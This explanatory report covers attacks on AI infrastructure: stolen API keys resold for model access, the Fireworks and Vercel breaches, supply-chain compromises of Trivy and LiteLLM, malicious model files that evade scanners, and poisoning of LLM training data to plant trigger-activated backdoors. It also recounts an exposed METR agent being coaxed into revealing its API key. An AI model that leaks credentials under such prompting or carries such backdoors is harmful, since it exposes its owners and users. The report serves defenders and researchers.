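Wiz traced two companies' keys after thieves stole them from one of the breached platforms. In both cases the first test came within 30 minutes, from a home internet address that was used to try several organisations' keys at once. Someone then made between 14 and 120 calls a day with the first key, which Wiz interprets as checking that it still worked. On the fourth day, the thieves made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and about 90 per cent succeeded.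 The second key was restricted and appeared after seven days in what looked like a reseller's pool. About 1.7 million calls came from a single address there in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded.

Both owners therefore had several days to cancel the key at almost no cost. Others have much less time. Unit 42, which calls the practice token jacking, responded to cases where criminals found accidentally exposed credentials and added them to a resale service within minutes. The victims incurred nearly $1 million in charges before they contained the theft.

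A working key may not give access to the best models, so many intruders next try to raise their permissions. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, retells a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The intruder had a long-term key to a cloud account but found that it did not allow access to the AI models. The intruder then obtained temporary credentials, used them to gain higher permissions, and used the provider's administrative website to meet the conditions for using the models. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, until the provider's limits slowed them. That is more than 1,600 a second, far too many for one person, and CrowdStrike thinks many came from a reseller's customers.

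Intruders can raise their permissions very quickly. In an earlier case reported by Sysdig, an intruder found Amazon keys in a publicly readable storage folder and became an administrator in under ten minutes, using AI models for much of the attack. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* notes that the folder held data for the victim's own AI system.

Intruders then create their own keys and accounts, because the owner could end the theft by cancelling the original key. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, UNC6993 tried to generate more API keys and enable the associated services, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another intruder signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements and chose expensive models. To get around the provider's limits on each account, the intruder kept creating service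 accounts and deleting them soon after, which Google calls "burn and rotate". The intruder also watched the victim's billing page to see how the costs were growing. Help Net Security mentions a backdoor account disguised as an internal tool for optimising bills.

Once they have access, intruders use the models themselves or resell the access. Some also use it to find more keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports on one such campaign, which Amazon disrupted in November 2026.

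The theft ends when the owner notices and revokes the keys. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes illicit services in early 2025 that tried to delay this by spreading their users over dozens or hundreds of stolen keys, so that no single owner's bill stood out. One service had 55 keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek alone. The thieves in Google's and Wiz's later cases instead ran up their victims' bills within hours. This may make sense when keys are plentiful, because the owner could revoke a key at any time. But the change in tactics may not be real, since investigators are much more likely to hear about a bill of $1 million than about 55 small ones.

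### The resale business

A reseller gateway is a service that pools and resells access to AI models, and that access is often stolen. Google calls these services LLM mixers, and Unit 42 calls them transfer stations. They are technically similar to the gateways that legitimate companies use. The customer pays, receives a key from the reseller, and sets their software to send requests to the reseller's address instead of the AI provider's. The gateway forwards each request using a real key from its pool, returns the answer and records the customer's usage. If an owner revokes a key, the gateway can switch to another. According to Unit 42, many of these services run on a few free programs written for routing AI requests, so a reseller doesn't need to build much.

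Breaking into companies' AI accounts and reselling the access are increasingly done by separate groups. In one investigation Google observed two groups working together, one that got into a company's AI systems and another that made money from them. In another case the attacker registered a web address that imitated one of the victim's internal machines, and used it to channel the company's AI access to a resale operation called newapi.pro. Specialisation makes the work easier for both sides, since the intruder doesn't need customers and the reseller doesn't need hacking skills. It also creates a price for stolen accounts. Collier says that criminals pay little for a personal AI account but will pay for a company's. Company accounts usually have higher limits, which would explain the difference.

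The customers are often developers who want a discount. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports discounts of up to 70 to 90 per cent off standard subscription prices. Other customers live where AI companies do not sell their services. Many of the advertisements Unit 42 found were on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, and in 2024 Sysdig listed people in sanctioned countries and users banned by AI companies as customers. Railway and OpenCode suspect that some customers want large numbers of answers for distillation, though Railway presents this as a theory.

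Buyers also take risks, because an operator who sells stolen access has little reason to treat them honestly. The operator can read everything they send through the gateway and may pass their requests to a weaker model than the one they paid for.

Resellers can also get cheap access without breaking into accounts. A service called Poison Claude charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price for Anthropic's models. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), its advertisements said it used the free credits that cloud companies give to new accounts, such as $100 from Amazon. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users. Services like this cheat the providers but don't leave a hacked company with a bill. Outsiders can't tell from the price alone whether a service uses stolen accounts or free credits.

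### What Jet Night's prices reveal

Jet Night is the reseller whose finances are easiest to examine. It offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. One thief who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. Dividing one by the other gives the average cost of a call:

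$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 per call

Since the bill was a little lower than $1 million and the number of calls a little higher than 500,000, the true average was somewhat under $2. At that price, a month's subscription pays for about 30 calls. A coding agent can easily make 30 calls while working on one task, and the plan has no limit. To pay the whole bill, Jet Night would have needed:

$1,000,000 ÷ $60 ≈ 16,700 monthly subscriptions

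That would cover less than eight hours of use. If customers had kept up the same rate around the clock for 30 days, Jet Night would have needed about 1.5 million subscribers.

Jet Night could not have made money at $60 a month if it had paid list price for this usage. It could charge so little and still profit because someone else paid. The victim probably lost far more than the thieves took in. If Jet Night had about as many customers as Poison Claude, it would have taken in about $53,000 a month, around a twentieth of what one victim was charged in a working day.

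Google also infers from the price gap that Jet Night can profit only with stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, because Poison Claude shows that free credits are another possible source. The traced keys and the outages that Jet Night announced on Telegram are better evidence. Google attributes those outages to victims revoking their keys.

The sum is incomplete because nobody outside Jet Night knows how many subscribers it has, what it pays for keys, or how many other keys it was using that day. Some of the calls may not have come from its subscribers. List prices also overstate what the AI provider spent answering the calls, so the economic loss was smaller than the bill.

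The cost per call varies widely. The two keys that Wiz traced were used for at least 1.7 million successful calls. Wiz puts the bill at more than $100,000 at list prices, or roughly 6 cents per call. Jet Night's calls cost about $2 each, over thirty times as much, presumably because they used more expensive models or much longer texts. A company therefore can't judge its losses from the number of calls.

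### Who ends up paying

AI companies usually bill at the end of a period, and Unit 42 notes that many don't limit use because they want to avoid interrupting their customers' work. A victim may therefore first learn of the theft from the invoice. Spending limits would cap the damage, and short-lived keys would give thieves less time, but the account owner has to set up both beforehand.

Unit 42 says victims have "very little recourse" to get their money back. The Railway breach suggests that their chances depend on the provider. By the time Railway published its report, Amazon and Google had begun refunds under their fraud policies, OpenAI was reviewing claims one by one, and Anthropic was still in discussions. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, was applying the no-refund rule in its terms. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers did not refund. A company that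 leaks its own key may recover less, because it has no supplier to blame and no publicity.

Some of the headline losses may describe the same event. Google, Unit 42 and Okta each report a bill of nearly $1 million without naming the victim, and Okta's wording is close enough to Unit 42's that at least those two could be one case. Okta also lists the theft of $600,000 in credits from an AI testing organisation, very likely METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, an attacker found the control panel of a METR agent open on the internet, got the agent to reveal its API key and used the key for about three weeks. The $600,000 is METR's estimate of what the credits would have been worth, not cash it had to pay.

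CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from "cost harvesting", in which attackers run up a bill to hurt the victim. It reports that, of the harmful effects listed in MITRE ATLAS, it observed cost harvesting most often between July 2025 and June 2026. This is weak evidence that many attackers want to do financial harm, because a saboteur and a careless reseller would leave much the same usage records, and resellers have an obvious profit motive.

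### Fireworks and its customers

Criminals broke into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. The company runs openly available models for more than 10,000 corporate customers, and investors had valued it at $17.5 billion that July.

Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. It initially said that someone had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, and that it had found no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or queries. Fireworks hired Unit 42 to investigate and published a fuller notice on 9 November. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that by then the company said a well-known, financially motivated criminal group had taken account and billing information as well as secrets.

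The second breach began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day the intruders used the provider to get into those machines and run their own program. Fireworks confirmed that they had reached internal data, invoices, payment histories and datasets. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, says the intruders took tens of thousands of files and have not been identified. It also links the loss of datasets and partly built models to the first breach, while Greig mentions datasets only with the second, and the public accounts do not show which is right.

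One of the customers was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. It used Fireworks partly for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Fireworks told its partners about the intrusion on 2 November. Notion's developers at first believed that only artificial test data had been exposed. Notion cut the connection the next morning and deleted its files at Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the stolen data might include real customer records, and by 8 November the two companies knew which records had been taken. Notion began telling customers on 9 November, 16 days after the intruders reached the machines.

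The intruders had obtained transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant from fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces. Most records did not include the author's name or workspace number, but they contained everything the users had typed. Anyone who had pasted a password or an API key into a chat had to replace it, because deleting the chat does not disable the key.

Notion's users lost data because of an attack on a company three steps up their supply chain, although Notion's own systems were never breached. Other customers of Fireworks were also affected. According to Inc. Russia, Uber notified almost 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken personal data such as their driving licence numbers. An intruder also obtained an access key that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks, and went on to publish a malicious extension.

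Nearly all of this information comes from Fireworks and its customers, and the first bulletin turned out to be incomplete. Fireworks believes the attackers wanted money and may have planned to sell access to AI models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. That motive fits the other attacks of that month, but it remains the victim's opinion.

### Vercel, and what its attacker claimed

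The attacker who broke into the hosting company Vercel in April 2026 made public claims about the breach. Vercel and Context.ai, which makes an AI tool for office work, have confirmed a short chain of events. An intruder broke into Context.ai's Amazon cloud the month before and probably took OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside a user's account at another without knowing the password. One of the tokens belonged to a Vercel employee who used Context.ai's tool. The attacker used it to take over the employee's Google work account, and from there got into some of Vercel's internal systems.

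Vercel lets customers mark environment variables as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading them later. The attacker read variables without this mark. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that Vercel said the theft affected the credentials of a "limited subset of customers" and told those customers to replace the credentials at once. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called the number of affected customers "quite limited" but did not give it, according to iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* (2026). Vercel also said it had checked its widely used open-source software and found it safe.

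The attacker claimed much more in an advertisement that appeared on a criminal forum before Vercel had announced anything, according to CDR.cz's *Útočník se dostal do Vercelu přes Context.ai* (2026). The attacker offered access keys, source code, databases and a file of about 580 employees' names and email addresses, and promised to delete the data for $2 million. Frances (2026), in *Vercel Confirms Breach as Hacker Demands $2 Million Ransom*, warns that nobody had independently verified the data. It was also unclear whether Vercel had paid, had refused or was negotiating.

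The early advertisement is good evidence that its writer knew about the breach, but not of how much was stolen. The writer also claimed to belong to the extortion group ShinyHunters, whose name might have frightened Vercel into paying. ShinyHunters denied involvement.

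## How does one tampered package reach thousands of AI developers?

Vercel had good reason to check its open-source software after the April breach, because an attacker who had altered it could have reached everyone who installed it, including developers without a Vercel account. This would have been a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier, component or tool they trust. Between 19 and 27 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP carried out a series of these attacks, tampering with a security scanner, a configuration checker, the AI gateway LiteLLM and a communications company's software. It used credentials from the scanner's users to get into LiteLLM.

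### Why installing a package is enough

A package is a program that normally runs with the privileges of the person who starts it. If a developer can open a file of cloud credentials, so can any package they install. Phones require the owner's permission before a new app can read the address book, but the standard installation tools for Python and JavaScript have no such step.

Developers also install many packages they never chose, because most packages depend on others that the installation tool fetches automatically. The security company SOCRadar (2026) notes that LiteLLM could arrive this way through AI frameworks such as CrewAI and MLflow. The author of a package usually states which versions of a dependency are acceptable, often any version above a certain number, and the tool picks the newest one that fits. This brings in bug fixes, but it also brings in a malicious release minutes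 after an attacker publishes it. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88 per cent) would have accepted the malicious versions of March 2026.

A build pipeline is a better target than a laptop because it runs unattended, so it has to hold credentials for private code, cloud services and publishing. It may also reinstall its packages many times a day. Anything that runs in the pipeline, including security tools, can often read those credentials. Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, thinks TeamPCP deliberately picked scanners and an AI gateway because such tools run where valuable credentials are likely to be.

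Some of those credentials are publishing tokens, which let the attacker release a malicious version of the victim's package. That version steals credentials from the pipelines of its users. Some of those users publish packages too, so the attacker can use their tokens to repeat the attack.

### From a security scanner to an AI gateway

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's GitHub automation in late February and stole a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing credentials and disabling the old ones.

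The rotation failed because it took a few days and Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes a statement from Aqua explaining that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new secrets as the team created them. Whether or not this happened, the attackers certainly kept some access, because they used it on 19 March.

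They used it to move Trivy's version tags. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to one state of the code. Pipelines commonly refer to a component by its tag, and whoever controls the project can make the tag point somewhere else. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines. A team that had deliberately stayed on an old version therefore received the malicious code without changing anything. The attackers copied the authors' names, dates and descriptions from the original changes, so the project's history looked ordinary at a glance. Their code stole the credentials and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

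Aqua gives two explanations for the one tag the attackers did not alter. GitHub's protection for finished releases may have blocked the change, or the attackers may have left the tag alone because it already pointed to the code they were building on, and moving it would have been awkward and might have drawn attention. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to rely on that protection. Aqua also warns that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the tags the attackers had altered.

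Aqua says it contained the attack in about three hours, but it lists one component as affected for almost twelve. The attackers returned on 22 March, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua found no sign that they had reached its paid products, which it builds on separate systems and updates from the free version only after a delay and a review.

By then the campaign had spread to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and to KICS, a tool from the security company Checkmarx that looks for mistakes in cloud configuration files. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) places the npm attack straight after Trivy. The KICS attack followed on 23 March, and according to HackerNoon (2026) the attackers hijacked all 35 of the tool's version tags.

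The attack reached LiteLLM the next day. LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy automatically without specifying a version, so it ran the malicious scanner, which stole the token LiteLLM used to publish to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* and HackerNoon disagree on which build service was involved, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* also traced the theft to Trivy.

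The attackers published two malicious versions, 13 minutes apart. The code in the first ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. The second also included a startup file, which Python runs whenever it starts, regardless of the program. FutureSearch says that installing this version was enough to start the theft, because the usual installation tool is itself a Python program.

The second version had a bug that exposed the attack. The startup file launched a new copy of Python, which ran the startup file again and launched another copy, until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how Callum McMahon, a FutureSearch researcher whose computer crashed this way, traced the crash to the new package and published the finding, which spread through developers' forums within the hour. PyPI blocked both versions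 46 minutes after the first appeared. Without the bug, they might well have stayed up much longer, since the theft had no visible effect.

The attackers tried to keep the discovery quiet. Boost Security says they used a hijacked GitHub account to close the public report of the problem, and made 70 of the company's private code repositories public. Bots also flooded the discussion. According to an analysis that FutureSearch cites, 76 per cent of the bot accounts overlapped with a network that had earlier disrupted discussion of Trivy.

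LiteLLM says that users of its official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components. Three days later, malicious versions of the package from Telnyx, a communications company, appeared on PyPI.

### Packages that spread themselves

TeamPCP appears to have chosen Trivy and LiteLLM for what their users' machines contained. A worm is malware that copies itself to new victims without the attacker's help, so no one has to pick each target. The best known in this field is Shai-Hulud, which infected more than 180 npm packages in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found a publishing token, it used the token to put copies of itself into other packages, whose users became the next victims. It also posted the stolen secrets in public GitHub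 repositories, where other criminals could collect them.

TeamPCP built its own worms. In the March npm attack, it used one that researchers call CanisterWorm, which installed a backdoor and spread it to other packages. In May 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud infected more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of which was the official Python package of the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM (2026) told its users that it was unaffected this time because its software contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads that package.

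News reports often attribute the original Shai-Hulud worm to TeamPCP as well. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) repeats the attribution but also quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, who rejects it. Eriksen says that TeamPCP cloned the worm later, that nothing connects the group to the 2025 attacks, and that the people behind those attacks may never be identified. This also applies to the attack on Nx, the package behind the UNC6426 intrusion. Eriksen's account is more specific, and it suggests that a group can do a lot of damage by adapting someone else's worm.

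Eriksen thinks the group was "not especially sophisticated" but quick to use other people's exploits and ideas, while Australian police describe it as a highly organised syndicate. On 26 August 2026 they arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that the police consider both men "principal participants" who received cryptocurrency for their work. These are allegations, and the police have not ruled out further arrests.

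TeamPCP's motives are not entirely clear either. Most of its actions fit theft for profit, but Aikido also found code that wiped machines located in Iran, which would make the group no money. State groups also tamper with packages, but TeamPCP doesn't seem to have needed a state's resources. Its operations probably belong at OC2 or OC3 on RAND's scale.

### The key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German report. The company moved releases to a private repository, began signing its container images and limited publishing to one account tied to a particular office laptop. Someone still published a malicious version on 21 October 2026.

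LiteLLM's root-cause analysis, which The Hacker News quotes at length, begins almost five months earlier. On 27 May, a configuration file that an employee had added to a public repository exposed the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team noticed and removed the file about three hours later, according to GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. The team also marked the keys in the file for revocation but never revoked the master key, which was still in copies of the file that other people had already made.

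On 10 October the attacker used the key to get into the agent tool. The tool held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to code. The token belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions, so the attacker gained control of every repository. Within minutes the attacker used the company's build jobs to extract the tokens of two more engineers, then deleted the records of those jobs.

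The release needed two approvals. Until that week, the account tied to the office laptop had to approve every release. LiteLLM had just relaxed that rule to publish bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them, and the attacker had three engineers' tokens. It is unclear whether the attacker had waited for the change or was lucky. An owner's token might also have been enough to get around the old rule.

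The attacker switched off the protection on the code, pointed the release pipeline at a lookalike repository, and used one token to start the release and another to approve it. The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The container images, including the one labelled "latest", which many people install by default, remained available for about two and a half hours.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. It also searched the gateway's database for the owner's API keys to AI providers, and the machine for the login files of AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, the security firm Socket cautions that this code shows what the attacker wanted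 but doesn't prove that any particular gateway lost its keys.

Some of the stolen credentials worked. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials could reach. Wiz recognised this as preparation for LLMjacking. In a small number of cases, the attacker also listed the victim's users and access keys.

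On the day of the attack, LiteLLM gave a different explanation. It suspected that the intruder had entered through a recently patched flaw and then found the engineers' tokens in log files, where an AI coding tool had left them. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator repeated this. LiteLLM has kept the early text online with a warning that parts of it were wrong. Companies that acted only on the first version may have sensibly patched their gateways and checked their logs, but not looked for old keys they had deleted but never revoked.

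No public evidence links this attacker to TeamPCP. The two alleged members had been under arrest for eight weeks when the malicious version came out, but other members may still be free, and any criminal who found the key in May could have used it.

### When the signature is genuine

After the March attack, in which the attackers uploaded the files themselves, FutureSearch reasonably argued that a PyPI feature called Trusted Publishers would have prevented it. With this feature, PyPI accepts a package only from a particular build pipeline, so a stolen publishing token is useless on its own. LiteLLM adopted the feature, but in October the attacker took over the pipeline, so the upload came from the source PyPI expected.

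The company admits that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was genuine, but it proved only that LiteLLM's pipeline had made the file, not that the pipeline had started from LiteLLM's code.

One safeguard is a provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how a piece of software was built, which users can check before installing it. But an attacker who controls the build pipeline can produce malicious software with a valid attestation. In September 2026, a month before the second attack on LiteLLM, Google reported that malware had obtained valid attestations this way.

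The October build records were accurate. Help Net Security reports that the container image's record listed its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". Anyone who compared the two names could have spotted the extra hyphen, but a user who checked only that the signature was valid would have found nothing wrong.

Google also described malware that hides in AI coding tools. Several of these tools can run commands automatically when a developer opens a project. Malware that adds itself to the settings for these commands can run again after the developer has removed the package that brought it. Developers also often allow these tools to read files and run commands, so malicious activity can look like the tool's normal activity.

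### Three ways to count the victims

Reports on these attacks give figures from zero to tens of thousands, mainly because they count different things. The largest figures are download counts. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions from March, and the estimate for October is similar.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one pipeline may fetch the same package hundreds of times and security researchers download malicious packages to study them. Nearly a third of the March downloads were of the version that did nothing unless a program loaded the gateway component. The count can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and copy it to many machines, and PyPI's records don't include container images.

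In August 2026, the security firm Hudson Rock obtained an archive of the stolen data, which made it possible to count the exposed organisations, meaning those whose secrets the attackers collected. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes 153 gigabytes of data in 433,909 files. The firm matched 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Siemens. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed the data is genuine and comes from several organisations.

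Another firm, CloudSEK, published a figure of more than 2,500 organisations at almost the same time. The two firms were probably counting the same stolen files, because CloudSEK's data came from about 434,000 files, almost exactly the number in Hudson Rock's archive. If so, CloudSEK's figure does not independently confirm Hudson Rock's.

Matching a record to a company is also uncertain. One record's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the leak was at its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other records contain working passwords and keys but no name, address or server to identify the owner. Hudson Rock can't warn these organisations, and its total doesn't include them.

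Most headlines blamed all this on the 40 minutes or so that LiteLLM's malicious versions were available. Hudson Rock's co-founder said the same, and GitGuardian repeated it. SOCRadar's analysis contradicts them. It found that 95 per cent of the affected organisations were already in the data before those versions appeared on 24 March, so they must have lost secrets in the earlier attacks, which began with Trivy. Taking the total as 2,500, the number that first appeared later is:

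2,500 × 0.05 = 125 organisations

The malicious LiteLLM versions were therefore downloaded some 47,000 times but probably added not much more than a hundred new names to the list. The numbers differ partly because many downloads were repeats, some victims could not be identified, and others were already on the list as Trivy users. SOCRadar's finding means that the "LiteLLM breach" was mostly a Trivy breach, and that a company that had never installed LiteLLM could still be in the archive.

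Breached organisations, where someone used the stolen secrets to get into systems or take data, are the smallest category. An exposed company may have replaced its credentials in time, or the thieves may never have tried them. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that its totals measure potential exposure, not the number of victims. Australian police estimate that the campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and that the group stole over 500,000 credentials, with repair costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of those organisations may not have been breached, since an FBI official described the same thousand as "potentially compromised".

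Public confirmations are much rarer. OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* recorded the first disclosure by a victim on 1 April, a week after the attack on LiteLLM. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* later reconstructed the attackers' likely routes into six organisations. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the second malicious LiteLLM release, although Wiz had already seen the attacker using stolen credentials. Some victims may not have known about a breach, and others may not have been required to disclose it.

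The March campaign also affected Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories. A supplier like this can hold material from several laboratories, including data that shows what they are training their models to do, yet most counts of affected organisations give it the same weight as a small firm that lost a single test password. A laboratory that checks every package its own engineers install can still lose data if a supplier's pipeline runs a tampered version of a scanner.

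## Can a model, dataset or agent add-on attack those who use it?

Besides packages, developers download trained models, training datasets and add-ons that teach an agent new tasks, and any of these can harm the person who uses it. Some files contain hostile code that runs when someone opens them and gives the attacker much the same access as a malicious package. A model file without hostile code can also be dangerous if the model has learned to misbehave. Security software can look for hostile code, but a learned behaviour is spread over millions or billions of numbers that look like any others.

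### Code that runs when a model loads

To share a model, a developer turns the objects in a program's memory into a file, which the recipient's computer turns back into objects. Python's usual tool for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and an instruction can call a function named in the file, with inputs the file also supplies. This lets pickle save almost any object. But the function may be one that starts other programs, so whoever wrote the file can run commands on the computer that loads it. PyTorch saves its models as pickle files inside an archive, and several other popular tools rely on pickle.

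The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's weights, with no instructions for the computer to run. The code that builds the model around those weights normally comes from a well-known library, but some publishers supply their own. Anyone who runs a stranger's loading code loses the protection that safetensors offers. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports publisher-supplied code in about 1 to 4 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the most widely used public hub, and on two similar sites. On PyTorch Hub every model came with its own code, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that the standard loading command downloads that code and runs it.

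Frameworks can also refuse to run code from a model file. But *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) points out that these safe modes block some harmless models too, so users may turn them off. Keras added a safe mode after version 2.12, but Smith and Ingram note that the framework still opens files from older versions in the old way, so an attacker can bypass the safe mode by making an old-style file.

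### Why most alarms are false

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files using lists of what to allow and what to forbid, but *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) argues that such lists are bound to be incomplete. An attacker can replace a forbidden function with a less familiar one that does the same job, or pack the file so that the framework can open it but the scanner can't. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested four scanners on 25 published variants of these tricks. ModelScan caught 9, PickleScan (which Hugging Face uses) 14, Fickling 18 and ModelAudit 19.

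A TensorFlow model can attack without using a forbidden function, by misusing the framework's legitimate functions to read files or contact a server. Nabeel and Starov (2026) warn in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* that the hubs' scanners miss some of this misuse. Two of the scanners that Ali and Case tested raised alarms about such models, but they raised the same alarms about harmless ones.

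Because of these weaknesses, some researchers load each model in a controlled environment and watch what it does to the computer. Two teams have done this on a large scale:

| Study | What the researchers ran | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* | 77,974 files from Hugging Face projects last updated in 2025 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case, main scan | 105,000 Hugging Face models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
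| Ali and Case, main scan | 40,000 models from the hubs ModelScope and Kaggle, same period | 0 | – |
| Ali and Case, continued scan | 224,164 Hugging Face models, up to 19 August 2026 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

The rates don't prove that the problem is growing. The earlier team only loaded its files, whereas Ali and Case also used theirs, and 19 of their 41 models did nothing malicious until they were used.

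"Malicious" in these studies also covers much more than criminal attacks. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 models, and two of the later 105, as real-world malware, or four in about 329,000. One of them posed as a version of Qwen, a popular Chinese model, but was about 10 kilobytes instead of the expected 300 megabytes or so. It gave the attacker a remote command line on the victim's machine. It had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case found it, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Many of the other files are probably demonstrations by researchers. Of the 84 "malicious" files in a standard test collection that both teams used, Ali and Case found 16 that only printed a message.

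Suspicious files outnumber malicious ones by far more. Ali and Case ran the four scanners on 10,000 models and got 565 alarms, of which 8 were correct. The main reason is that a function on the forbidden list often has innocent uses, and a scanner that only reads the file can't tell what the function will do. The rarity of real attacks makes this worse. In the test collection, PickleScan wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless files. At that rate, 100,000 uploads would produce:

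100,000 × 16/252 ≈ 6,300 false alarms

Going by the table, the same uploads would contain about 40 malicious models. An accurate headline about thousands of suspicious models can therefore give readers almost no idea how many attacks there are.

Watching a model run, by contrast, can miss malicious models. Ali and Case's tool raised no false alarms on the test collection but found only 5 of the 8 malicious models among the 10,000, so the table probably understates the true numbers. The tool can also miss code that waits for a certain date or input, or that needs Windows. Ali and Case recommend using both methods.

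A dataset can also carry code, usually in a script that loads it. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face itself began with a dataset.

### What 250 documents can teach a model

An attacker who can't run code on a developer's machine may still be able to influence what the developer's model learns by planting material in its training data, which is called data poisoning. The aim is often to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

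In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could cheaply poison training data by buying expired web addresses that public datasets still pointed to, or by tampering with Wikipedia. But most researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scaled the training text with model size, at about 20 tokens for each parameter, and also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100,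 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. For the largest model, the poison made up this share of the training data:

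250 documents × 1,680 tokens ÷ 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016 per cent

Under the old assumption, an attacker would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens instead of 420,000.

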